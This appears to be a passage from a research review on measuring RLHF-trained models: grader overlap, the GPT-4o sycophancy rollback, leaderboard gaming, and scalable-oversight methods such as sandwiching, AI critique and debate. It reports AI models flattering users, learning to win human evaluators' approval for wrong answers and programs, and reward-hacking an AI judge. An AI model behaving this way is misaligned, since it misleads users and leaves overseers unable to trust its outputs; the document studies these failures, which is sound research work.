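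The held-out labelers' judgments are more informative because these labelers had not been screened. But they came from the same vendors as the training labelers, worked for the same client, and presumably followed the same written instructions. OpenAI's labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that more study was needed on how different instructions and interfaces affect labelers' preferences. Using a vendor with a different workforce and different instructions could have tested the influence of both.

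The choice of baseline also made the test less sensitive. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so graders of almost any taste would have noticed the difference. In the standard logistic model of preferences, a bias just strong enough to turn an even contest into a 57 percent win rate would raise an 81 percent win rate only to 85 percent. That 4-point effect is hard to detect when the reported margin of error is 3 points. The same bias could decide which model comes out ahead when the two are nearly level. Developers now often make such close comparisons, as Cohere did when its Command A model finished at 50.4 percent against GPT-4o.

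The five-group test also measures accuracy over pairs of outputs, most of which came from models that OpenAI had not yet optimised against a reward model. A group difference that lowers accuracy by 2.8 points on average could have a larger or smaller effect among the top-scoring outputs that training favours, and the average does not show which.

### Why question writers leave a stronger mark

In 2019, Geva and colleagues found a fall of up to 23 points for unseen question writers, far more than the 2.8 points for unseen labelers. Their other experiments suggest that this happened because a writer's identity carried information about the right answer. When they told a model who had written each question, its accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on one dataset and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on another. A rise from 53.6 to 55.3 percent on the third could have been chance.

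The model could often tell who wrote a question from its wording alone. On one dataset it recognised the five most productive writers with scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On another it scored 0.8 for one writer who wrote 24 percent of the questions. On the dataset with 380 writers, its scores stayed below 0.5, which fits the finding that seeing a writer's questions made little difference there.

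Picking one of two answers leaves much less of a labeler's personal habits in the data than writing a whole question does, which probably explains most of the contrast with InstructGPT. But the effect in the experiments was strongest where a few people did most of the work, so a team that collects most of its preference comparisons from a handful of labelers has more reason to worry about their habits than one that spreads the work widely. InstructGPT's labelers also wrote example answers, which could have passed their writing habits on to the model.

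### Training on one group's feedback

Labelers from the same vendors may be too alike to reveal a bias specific to their pool, but people from different demographic groups might reveal it. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 online workers about pairs of comments, often toxic, that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as women or men. Workers decided whether a moderator would have to treat the two comments alike. They also guessed how the average American would answer.

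The researchers then added labels from an earlier study, trained separate classifiers on each demographic group's labels, and tested every classifier on every group's labels. This is the crossed design needed to measure home advantage, although the models only predicted judgments and did not produce text. The table gives the classifiers' balanced accuracy, which weights both possible answers equally, so guessing scores 50 percent. The last column, calculated from the researchers' figures, shows how much better a group's own classifier did than the other group's, averaged over the two sets of labels.

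| Groups (A and B) | A's labels: trained on A | A's labels: trained on B | B's labels: trained on B | B's labels: trained on A | Average home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 62.0 | 62.7 | 59.8 | 60.7 | −0.8 |
| Non-white and white | 55.6 | 58.4 | 66.5 | 58.1 | +2.8 |
| Under 38 and 38 or over | 60.5 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 62.9 | +0.9 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 57.7 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 58.8 | −0.1 |

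Agis Lerner and colleagues saw no clear tendency for classifiers to do best on their own group, and three of the four average own-group advantages are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception is race, but there the classifier trained on white annotators' labels did better on both sets of labels, by 8.4 points on white annotators' and 2.8 points on everyone else's. The white group was larger, so its classifier may have had more data to learn from. Whose labels were used for testing often mattered most. For instance, labels from people aged 38 or over were easier to predict than those from younger people, whichever group supplied the training data.

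This evidence is too weak to show that demographic overlap is harmless. The researchers lacked data on workers' personal opinions, so they trained these classifiers on workers' guesses about the average American. Two groups with different views may well make similar guesses, which would hide any advantage a classifier gets from being graded by the group whose judgments trained it. The classifiers were also weak, with most scores between 55 and 65 percent, and nobody optimised a model against them.

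A more recent experiment did train language models on each group's own opinions. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained separate copies of seven models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants. Each group in a pair contributed the same number of ratings.

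The copies' scores varied with whose ratings they were trained on. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between copies trained on white and Black participants' ratings was similar. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. These differences plausibly arose because the groups rated the same answers differently. Conservative and Black participants had judged the answers more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants had, and men had judged them less toxic than women had.

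These results don't show whether each group would favor the copies it trained, because an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, did all the scoring. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against human experts and found 85 percent agreement, but a single grader's scores can show only that the copies differ. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness much as the liberal participants would, it would favor the copies they trained. Conservatives might have given the same answers the opposite ranking. Having each group grade both copies would have shown whether the 5-point gap reflects better answers or the grader's preferences.

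### Users who train and grade the same product

Developers of consumer chatbots can use their own users as graders, a much larger pool than any vendor's. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company's evaluations failed to catch this.

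The update had added, among other changes, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results were favorable, as were those of most of the company's automated tests, but none of the automated tests tracked sycophancy.

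OpenAI's expert testers are employees who talk to each new model and know the company's written principles for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy. A few of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the numbers, and it released the model because users in the test seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

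The users in the A/B test may never have pressed the buttons that trained the model, and their conversations were new, so the test data were fresh in the usual sense. But the users came from the same population as those who had pressed the buttons, and one of the test's measures was the same signal that had served as a reward. If users tend to press thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, training will make the model more agreeable and the test will show an improvement. The expert testers, who had different standards and no part in that feedback loop, did notice something wrong.

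OpenAI's account does not prove that the overlap caused the failure. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also published no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how far the test overstated the model's quality.

There is also a case for trusting users, since the product is for them. Within two days of the full release, their feedback was among the signals that convinced OpenAI something was wrong. It seems users could recognise the problem, but not by quickly rating a single answer. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this reading, users can grade a week's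 conversations well even if they grade single replies poorly.

OpenAI's announced remedies vary in how much independence they add. The company said it would test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B results look good. Both measures add a standard other than users' immediate approval. It also planned an optional trial phase for users before some releases, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also mentions more ways for users to give direct feedback. Volunteers' written comments may reveal problems that a feedback button would miss, but the volunteers still come from the same public and are probably among its more enthusiastic members.

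### Public voting leaderboards

On a public leaderboard, any visitor can be a grader. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, lets visitors type a prompt, shows them answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and assumes that

probability that i beats j = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The visitors' prompts are also useful for training. A developer that connects its own model to the site receives every prompt sent to that model, and other developers can request a fifth of the data involving their models, including votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while the developers of 83 open-weight models had together received 30 percent. Many of the researchers work at Cohere,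 which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

To test how training on Arena data affects performance, researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of training examples taken from the Arena, which was 0, 30 or 70 percent. They compared each copy with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 42.7 percent at the 30 percent share and 49.9 percent at the 70 percent share. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, in the same order.

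Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena, since the gain did not carry over to the other test. The gain is large, but it doesn't measure how much training on Arena data helps with Arena voters, because GPT-4o, not visitors to the site, judged the three copies' ArenaHard answers. ArenaHard rankings closely follow the Arena's own, with a reported correlation of 98.6 percent, but that figure describes models in general, not models trained on Arena data. MMLU is also a poor contrast because it tests knowledge, and a model could become much better at answering open-ended requests without scoring any higher on it.

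Familiar prompts may explain some of the gain. Visitors repeat their own prompts and each other's. In the data that Cohere received, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Software developers are overrepresented among visitors, and a published sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. A model trained on Arena data can learn what these visitors ask about as well as what kinds of answers they prefer. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test the copies on other people's prompts with Arena voters, and on Arena prompts with other graders.

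Developers can also fit a model to the voters without training on their data. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let some companies test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with the voters in place of the reward model.

Part of such a developer's gain is luck. The researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52 percent of the time. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If all 27 versions of a model were equally good and each score had that margin, the best one would still score about 20 points above their average. The researchers also found a benefit in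 simulations, but they describe its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

Fresh votes would remove the luck, but not whatever made one version suit these voters better than another. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The margins of error were wide enough that much of this gap could also be chance. New visitors to the site would confirm whatever part of the gap was real, but only people from outside that group could show whether the higher-scoring version was better for anyone else.

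## Approval compared with known answers, and tests of debate and critique

New graders cannot reveal a bias that all graders share. To detect such a bias, an evaluator needs a measurement that does not depend on graders' approval.

Some tasks have a known answer that can be checked, such as whether a program passes its tests. Where no answer key exists, someone can plant an error in an output, record what it is and see whether graders find it. Or a better-informed expert can score the work, such as a person who has read the whole document when the graders saw only part of it. A planted error tests only whether graders notice that error. Scoring against an answer key doesn't depend on anyone's tastes, but experts have tastes of their own and often disagree.

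With an answer key, an evaluator can work out how much approval goes to wrong outputs. Let A be the share of outputs that graders approve, E the share on which their verdict is mistaken, and C the share that are correct. Then

share of outputs that are wrong and approved = (A + E − C) / 2

because A + E counts these outputs twice and every correct output once. If graders approve 60 percent of outputs, make mistakes on 30 percent, and 50 percent are correct, then 20 percent are wrong and approved.

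### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison before and after feedback training. For question answering, they used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. For programming, a second model wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS collection. A solution counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

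The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a task-specific reward model, built from people's verdicts on arguments in an earlier debate experiment, and once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for code, so they first watched how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

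The team recruited 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the models' answers to questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge their programs. It had dropped other recruits for carelessness, cheating or blind agreement with the model. The evaluators had 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program, could run the code on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after feedback training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

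| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

All figures are percentages or percentage points. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three runs. If it had not changed at all, outputs that were both wrong and approved would have increased by 10.8, 8.4 and 14.4 points, according to the formula above. On programming, this increase equals the total rise in approval. With the task-specific reward model, it exceeds the total rise, so evaluators must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

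Error rates rose for 71 percent of evaluators in the first run, 76 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the results. Reduced effort does not explain them either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests.

Replacing the graders would not have fixed this evaluation. For question answering, the training labels came from other people in earlier projects, so the evaluators were already new. They were also blinded and had a financial incentive to be accurate. Even so, what the models had learned about satisfying the original labelers, or about passing easy tests, also won the evaluators' approval. If Wen and colleagues had measured only approval, they would have reported three successful training runs.

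### Better rewards and a disputed set-up

The researchers then trained the models by rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' false approvals increased far less than before. On question answering, many evaluators chose "not sure" because the new reward had not taught the model to explain itself well. Measuring approval alone would therefore have missed a real improvement, the opposite of the earlier error.

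Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far the original result applies to ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound correct, though it has little chance of learning to be correct. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

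Chandna and colleagues repeated the run with the general reward model, using a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, it learned little beyond guessing, though accuracy no longer fell as reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would still have approved more wrong answers from the model trained with these changes. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because human evaluators with little time cannot read everything either.

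The objection is a strong reason to doubt the size of the effect and to doubt that it is typical of RLHF. It does not invalidate the finding that blinded people approved more outputs and were wrong more often. It may even strengthen the case for answer keys, because if the training code had serious faults, the approval figures showed no sign of them.

Later experiments with other set-ups showed similar gaps. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), feedback training raised the share of responses with the top rating by 48 percent, to above 80 percent, but misleading language also became more common. On a set of political questions, the use of weasel words rose by about 9.8 percent. However, these categories describe wording, and deciding whether a phrase is a weasel word also takes judgment.

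Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner replication in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with an AI judge in place of people. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style mathematics and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its answer. They used the reference answers only to measure the result. On held-out problems, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole visible solution, so missing text cannot be the cause.

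### Sandwiching

If unaided graders miss errors, an AI assistant might help them find more. This is part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may know more than their supervisors. Testing whether the assistance works requires someone who knows the right answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design for such tests called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Cotra.

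The researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight method under test, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. When they believe they have succeeded, the experts score the result. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the process, aiming for a method that works on the first attempt without expert correction. Because the experts contribute nothing until the end, their standards cannot influence the training, and the participants' satisfaction with their own work does not count towards the score.

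Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used questions from MMLU, and the other used QuALITY with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the story. The data-labeling company Surge AI supplied five participants for each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter assistant and then another 100 alone.

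| Accuracy (percent) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, votes combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The assisted participants did better than either people or the model alone. These figures exclude one person per task, who scored 84 and 89 percent without help, too high to serve as the less capable side of the sandwiching design. The design calls for these exclusions, but they make it harder to see cases where assistance adds nothing. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not. This seems to have mattered little, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

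Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose 26 points, from 54 to 80 percent, while accuracy rose 18 points. On QuALITY, confidence rose 37 points and accuracy rose 28. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time on MMLU and 88 percent on QuALITY. Asking participants how much the assistant had helped would probably have overstated the benefit.

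The assistant is long obsolete, but the experiment also had a limit that newer models do not remove, because nobody trained a model on the assisted answers. A policy trained on them could have learned to exploit whatever errors the assisted people still made, and the known-answer score of a fixed model doesn't measure how well the method would work under that training.

### Critics and graders from one pool

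Critique is a more specific kind of assistance, in which a model points out flaws and a person decides what to make of them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. The share of the model's own summaries in which they found something to criticise rose from 54 percent when they worked alone to 78 percent with the critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

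The critique model had learned from the same pool of labelers, so the lower ratings could mean either that the labelers noticed more real flaws or that they accepted whatever the model suggested. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had labelers write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record the flaw. Other labelers found the recorded flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 percent without them, which is good evidence that the critiques helped people see real errors.

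The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether the other critiques were valid. They accepted 71 percent of those written with assistance and 73 percent of those written without. Assisted labelers wrote more critiques, so the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. These validity figures depend much more on the pool's own judgment than the planted flaws do.

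Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. Contractors from the same pool that had worked on ChatGPT's training planted the bugs, rated the critiques used to train CriticGPT, wrote the human critiques it was compared with, and graded the comparison. The graders did not know who or what had written a critique, and in the evaluation nobody graded their own. The second precaution was sensible because contractors had typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did during data collection.

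Graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques of naturally occurring bugs to those of human contractors in 63 percent of comparisons. These graders came from the pool used for training, and McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects preference rates and may make a model look better than it is. They trusted the test with planted bugs more, where the grader sees a description of the bug and decides whether the critique mentions it. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors, who had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Graders also agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it missed other problems or contained trivial complaints.

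CriticGPT had a different advantage on planted bugs, because most of its training data contained bugs of the same kind. One version did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it had learned to leave out types of error that contractors rarely planted. New graders would not have removed this overlap between the training and test errors.

The team also ran a test that did not depend on the pool's opinion. Contractors saw two solutions to a competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to find a passing one but gave the critic a single attempt. The result is still a reason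 for caution about the 63 percent, because critiques are meant to make training labels more accurate and this was the only experiment that measured the accuracy of contractors' choices directly.

### Debate judged against the facts

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides between them. Researchers usually score a debate by whether the judge picks the known correct answer, so a judge's preference for certain arguments cannot raise the score by itself. The choice of judges, tasks and baselines still affects the outcome.

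The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an earlier finding that judges agree more often with a stronger consultant, whichever side it is on, and so become less accurate. Debate may therefore do better than consultancy because consultancy makes judges worse. In early experiments, the judge could not read the story the debaters quoted, and debate helped in several of them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, so part of the gain probably came from retrieving evidence.

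Some recent projects choose judges for their prior beliefs, which makes a shared bias part of the experiment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and scored their verdicts on factual claims. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, extended this to ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They recruited 507 people, each of whom judged one case, and aimed for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the cases. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy. The debate group began well below the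 50 percent expected from guessing, so judges who merely lost confidence in their first answer and guessed would have gained 8.7 of the 16.3 points. The other 7.6 points are harder to dismiss, but 57.6 percent is still a modest score for a choice between two statements.

When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, the results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer a possible reason for such differences. In their experiments on code and logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer, a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge ruled on whether it was correct. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong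 answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer much less often once the critic had spoken. With only five pairings, this explanation remains a hypothesis.

All these experiments measure a judge's accuracy at one moment. Kenton and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains against the judge, which McAleese's team had called the ideal test of critiques but found too expensive. The model wrote solutions in one role and criticized them in another, and a weaker AI judged the solutions. On held-out mathematics problems, the best accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. Training directly on the reference answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy then stayed near its peak with debate but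 fell without it, which is the more useful result for a developer who has no answer key.

The protection depended on a limit of up to 150 words on each critique. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic's messages grew long, and the critic won almost every case because the judge favored length. The limit prevented this but did not remove the judge's bias, which the researchers found because they already knew the right answers.

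### When the assistant changes the grader

Assistance changes the judgment used as the measure, a difficulty that ordinary grading does not have. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters saw an AI assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning. When the assistant was wrong, they did worse than raters with no help. Showing two outputs with opposite verdicts seemed to reduce the problem, which is a point in favor of debate.

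Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader test, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's own 37.7 percent. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from people adopting the model's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes.

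Agreement between assisted graders is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose two people give yes-or-no verdicts, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 58 percent of cases. Now suppose both always follow an assistant that is right 75 percent of the time. Their agreement rises to 100 percent but their accuracy rises by only 5 percentage points, so using agreement to measure quality would greatly overstate the improvement.

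Bowman and colleagues' results offer weak, inconsistent evidence that an assistant can lead people into the same errors. Combining several people's votes helps only if their errors differ. On MMLU, combining votes added 8.8 points for unassisted people but only 2.6 for assisted ones, as one would expect if the assisted people shared more errors. On QuALITY, however, it added 1.4 points without assistance and 9.2 with it, perhaps because people used the assistant to look up different parts of the story.

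The CriticGPT project produced another ambiguous result. OpenAI took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT identified a problem in an answer, OpenAI showed contractors the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractors said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed answers rated flawless without a critique, only 6 percent received similarly poor ratings. The difference may consist of real errors that people had missed, but it may also include complaints that people would never have thought of themselves and accepted because they sounded reasonable. Without known answers for these cases, the two rates are not enough to determine how much each contributed. CriticGPT also selected the cases behind the 24 percent figure, so the two groups of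 answers may differ.

Hiring a second pool of graders can also fail as a remedy when both pools work with the same critic. Two vendors' graders may have different tastes, but the critic's errors will affect both. A bias the critic learned from one pool's labels then spreads to every pool that uses the critic. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk when they write that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new and consistent ones.

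### Where answers are known

An obvious objection to all these tests is that they cover the tasks where oversight is least needed. If a developer can check every answer automatically, it can train on those checks and doesn't need graders. Kenton and colleagues make this point about their mathematics problems, and say debate would be useful for summaries of long documents, open-ended research and value judgments. Elasky and colleagues likewise treat any benefit outside code and logic as an open question.

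Researchers have made easy tasks hard for graders by setting a time limit, hiding the story the questions are about, or choosing judges from outside the field. This lets them check the graders' judgments against known answers, but the graders' ignorance is artificial. A person who has not had time to read a story lacks facts that a quotation can supply, whereas someone assessing a research plan may have all the facts and still misjudge it. An assistant that is good at finding quotations might not help them assess the plan.

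Planted errors can test more kinds of work than answer keys can, because a researcher can hide an error in a legal memo or a research plan as easily as in a program. But people can plant only the errors they think of. In the CriticGPT data, planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than the natural bugs that contractors had already found, so a detection rate on one set is a poor guide to the other. Experts can also assess work with no single right answer, but using them brings back human judgment and possibly the same common bias. Developers also want more than correctness. For example, they want answers to have the right tone, which answer keys and planted errors cannot measure and which, on Coyne's extension view, is for the designers to decide.

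Failure on a known-answer test is more informative than success. If graders approve wrong programs even when they can run the code, developers have little reason to trust their approval of strategic advice that nobody can check for years. Doing well on mathematics is necessary, but it predicts success on open-ended work only if graders make similar mistakes there. Developers can get some evidence of whether they do by mixing checkable items and planted errors into the open-ended work, so that graders cannot tell which verdicts will be checked.

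## AI judges that both train and score a model

People grade slowly, so developers use AI judges for much of the scoring that cannot be done with an answer key, both during and after training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) paid $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the 6,400 answers in one training run. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need about 107 hours.

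Low prices also encourage overlap, because a judge good and cheap enough for training is convenient for evaluation too. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers commonly used the most advanced models, such as GPT-4, both to write training data and to score the results. *Rubric Dropout* trained against GPT-4o-mini and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks, because it cost 20 times as much for input text and 25 times as much for output.

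On the other hand, AI judges make overlap much easier to measure, because a second AI judge needs only the saved answers, while a second pool of people has to be hired and briefed. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied eleven models that answer questions about images. The models graded their own conversations and one another's, producing 1.74 million verdicts.

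### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues use the term preference leakage for inflated scores that arise because the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. They call the trained model the student, and they define three kinds of relatedness between judge and data writer:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
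- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so share much of their design and training data.

To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers. They then compared the copies in pairs, with the data writers as judges. If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, the preference leakage score is

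½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

where AVG(i, j) is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). Suppose each judge prefers its own student 60 percent of the time. Each student then has a win rate of 60 percent from its own judge and 40 percent from the other, so each term is (60 − 50) / 50 and the score is 20 percent.

When two students compete only with each other, one's wins are the other's losses, and the formula reduces to

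g / (4m(1 − m))

Here g is the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, and m is the average of those win rates. The score equals the gap, which is the home advantage, when the students are evenly matched, and is somewhat larger when they are not. The 12-point gap that Bansal and Maini found between GPT-4o and Claude would give a score of 12 percent.

| Data writers and judges | Mistral, ArenaHard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, average | Qwen, ArenaHard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, average |
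|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 37.1 | 18.6 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The scores are percentages, and AlpacaEval is a set of 805 general requests. A score of 27.9 percent means that GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings of the same Qwen student differed by up to 28 points, which is more than enough to reverse most published rankings.

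All the large scores involve Gemini, so it probably judges differently from GPT-4o and LLaMA. The scores near zero do not show that GPT-4o and LLaMA are unbiased, since a bias they share would leave no gap between them. The formula also cannot show which judge in a pair is biased, because both of its terms contain the same gap.

Greater distance between the judge and the model that wrote the training data reduced bias, though sometimes by less than one might expect. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6 percent when the same model wrote the data and judged. Li and colleagues then had these students write the training data for a second generation of students. The original judges still favored the students descended from their own data, with scores of 19.3 percent when the prompts were the same as before and 22.3 percent when they were different. Replacing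 the judges with close relatives, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reduced the score to 8.9 percent. Older relatives, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, reduced it to 2.8 percent, but these models are weaker, and a judge that often picks at random will show little bias of any kind.

The training method mattered even more. All these students learned by imitating a model's answers. When the researchers instead had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between the student's own answers, and trained on those choices with direct preference optimisation, the score fell from 23.6 to 5.2 percent. This fits the earlier finding that human question writers influenced models strongly and labelers only weakly. However, the researchers trained for only one round on a fixed set of choices. Reinforcement learning against a judge keeps producing new answers and rewarding those the judge scores highly, so it can pick up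 biases that a fixed set would not contain.

### Self-preference

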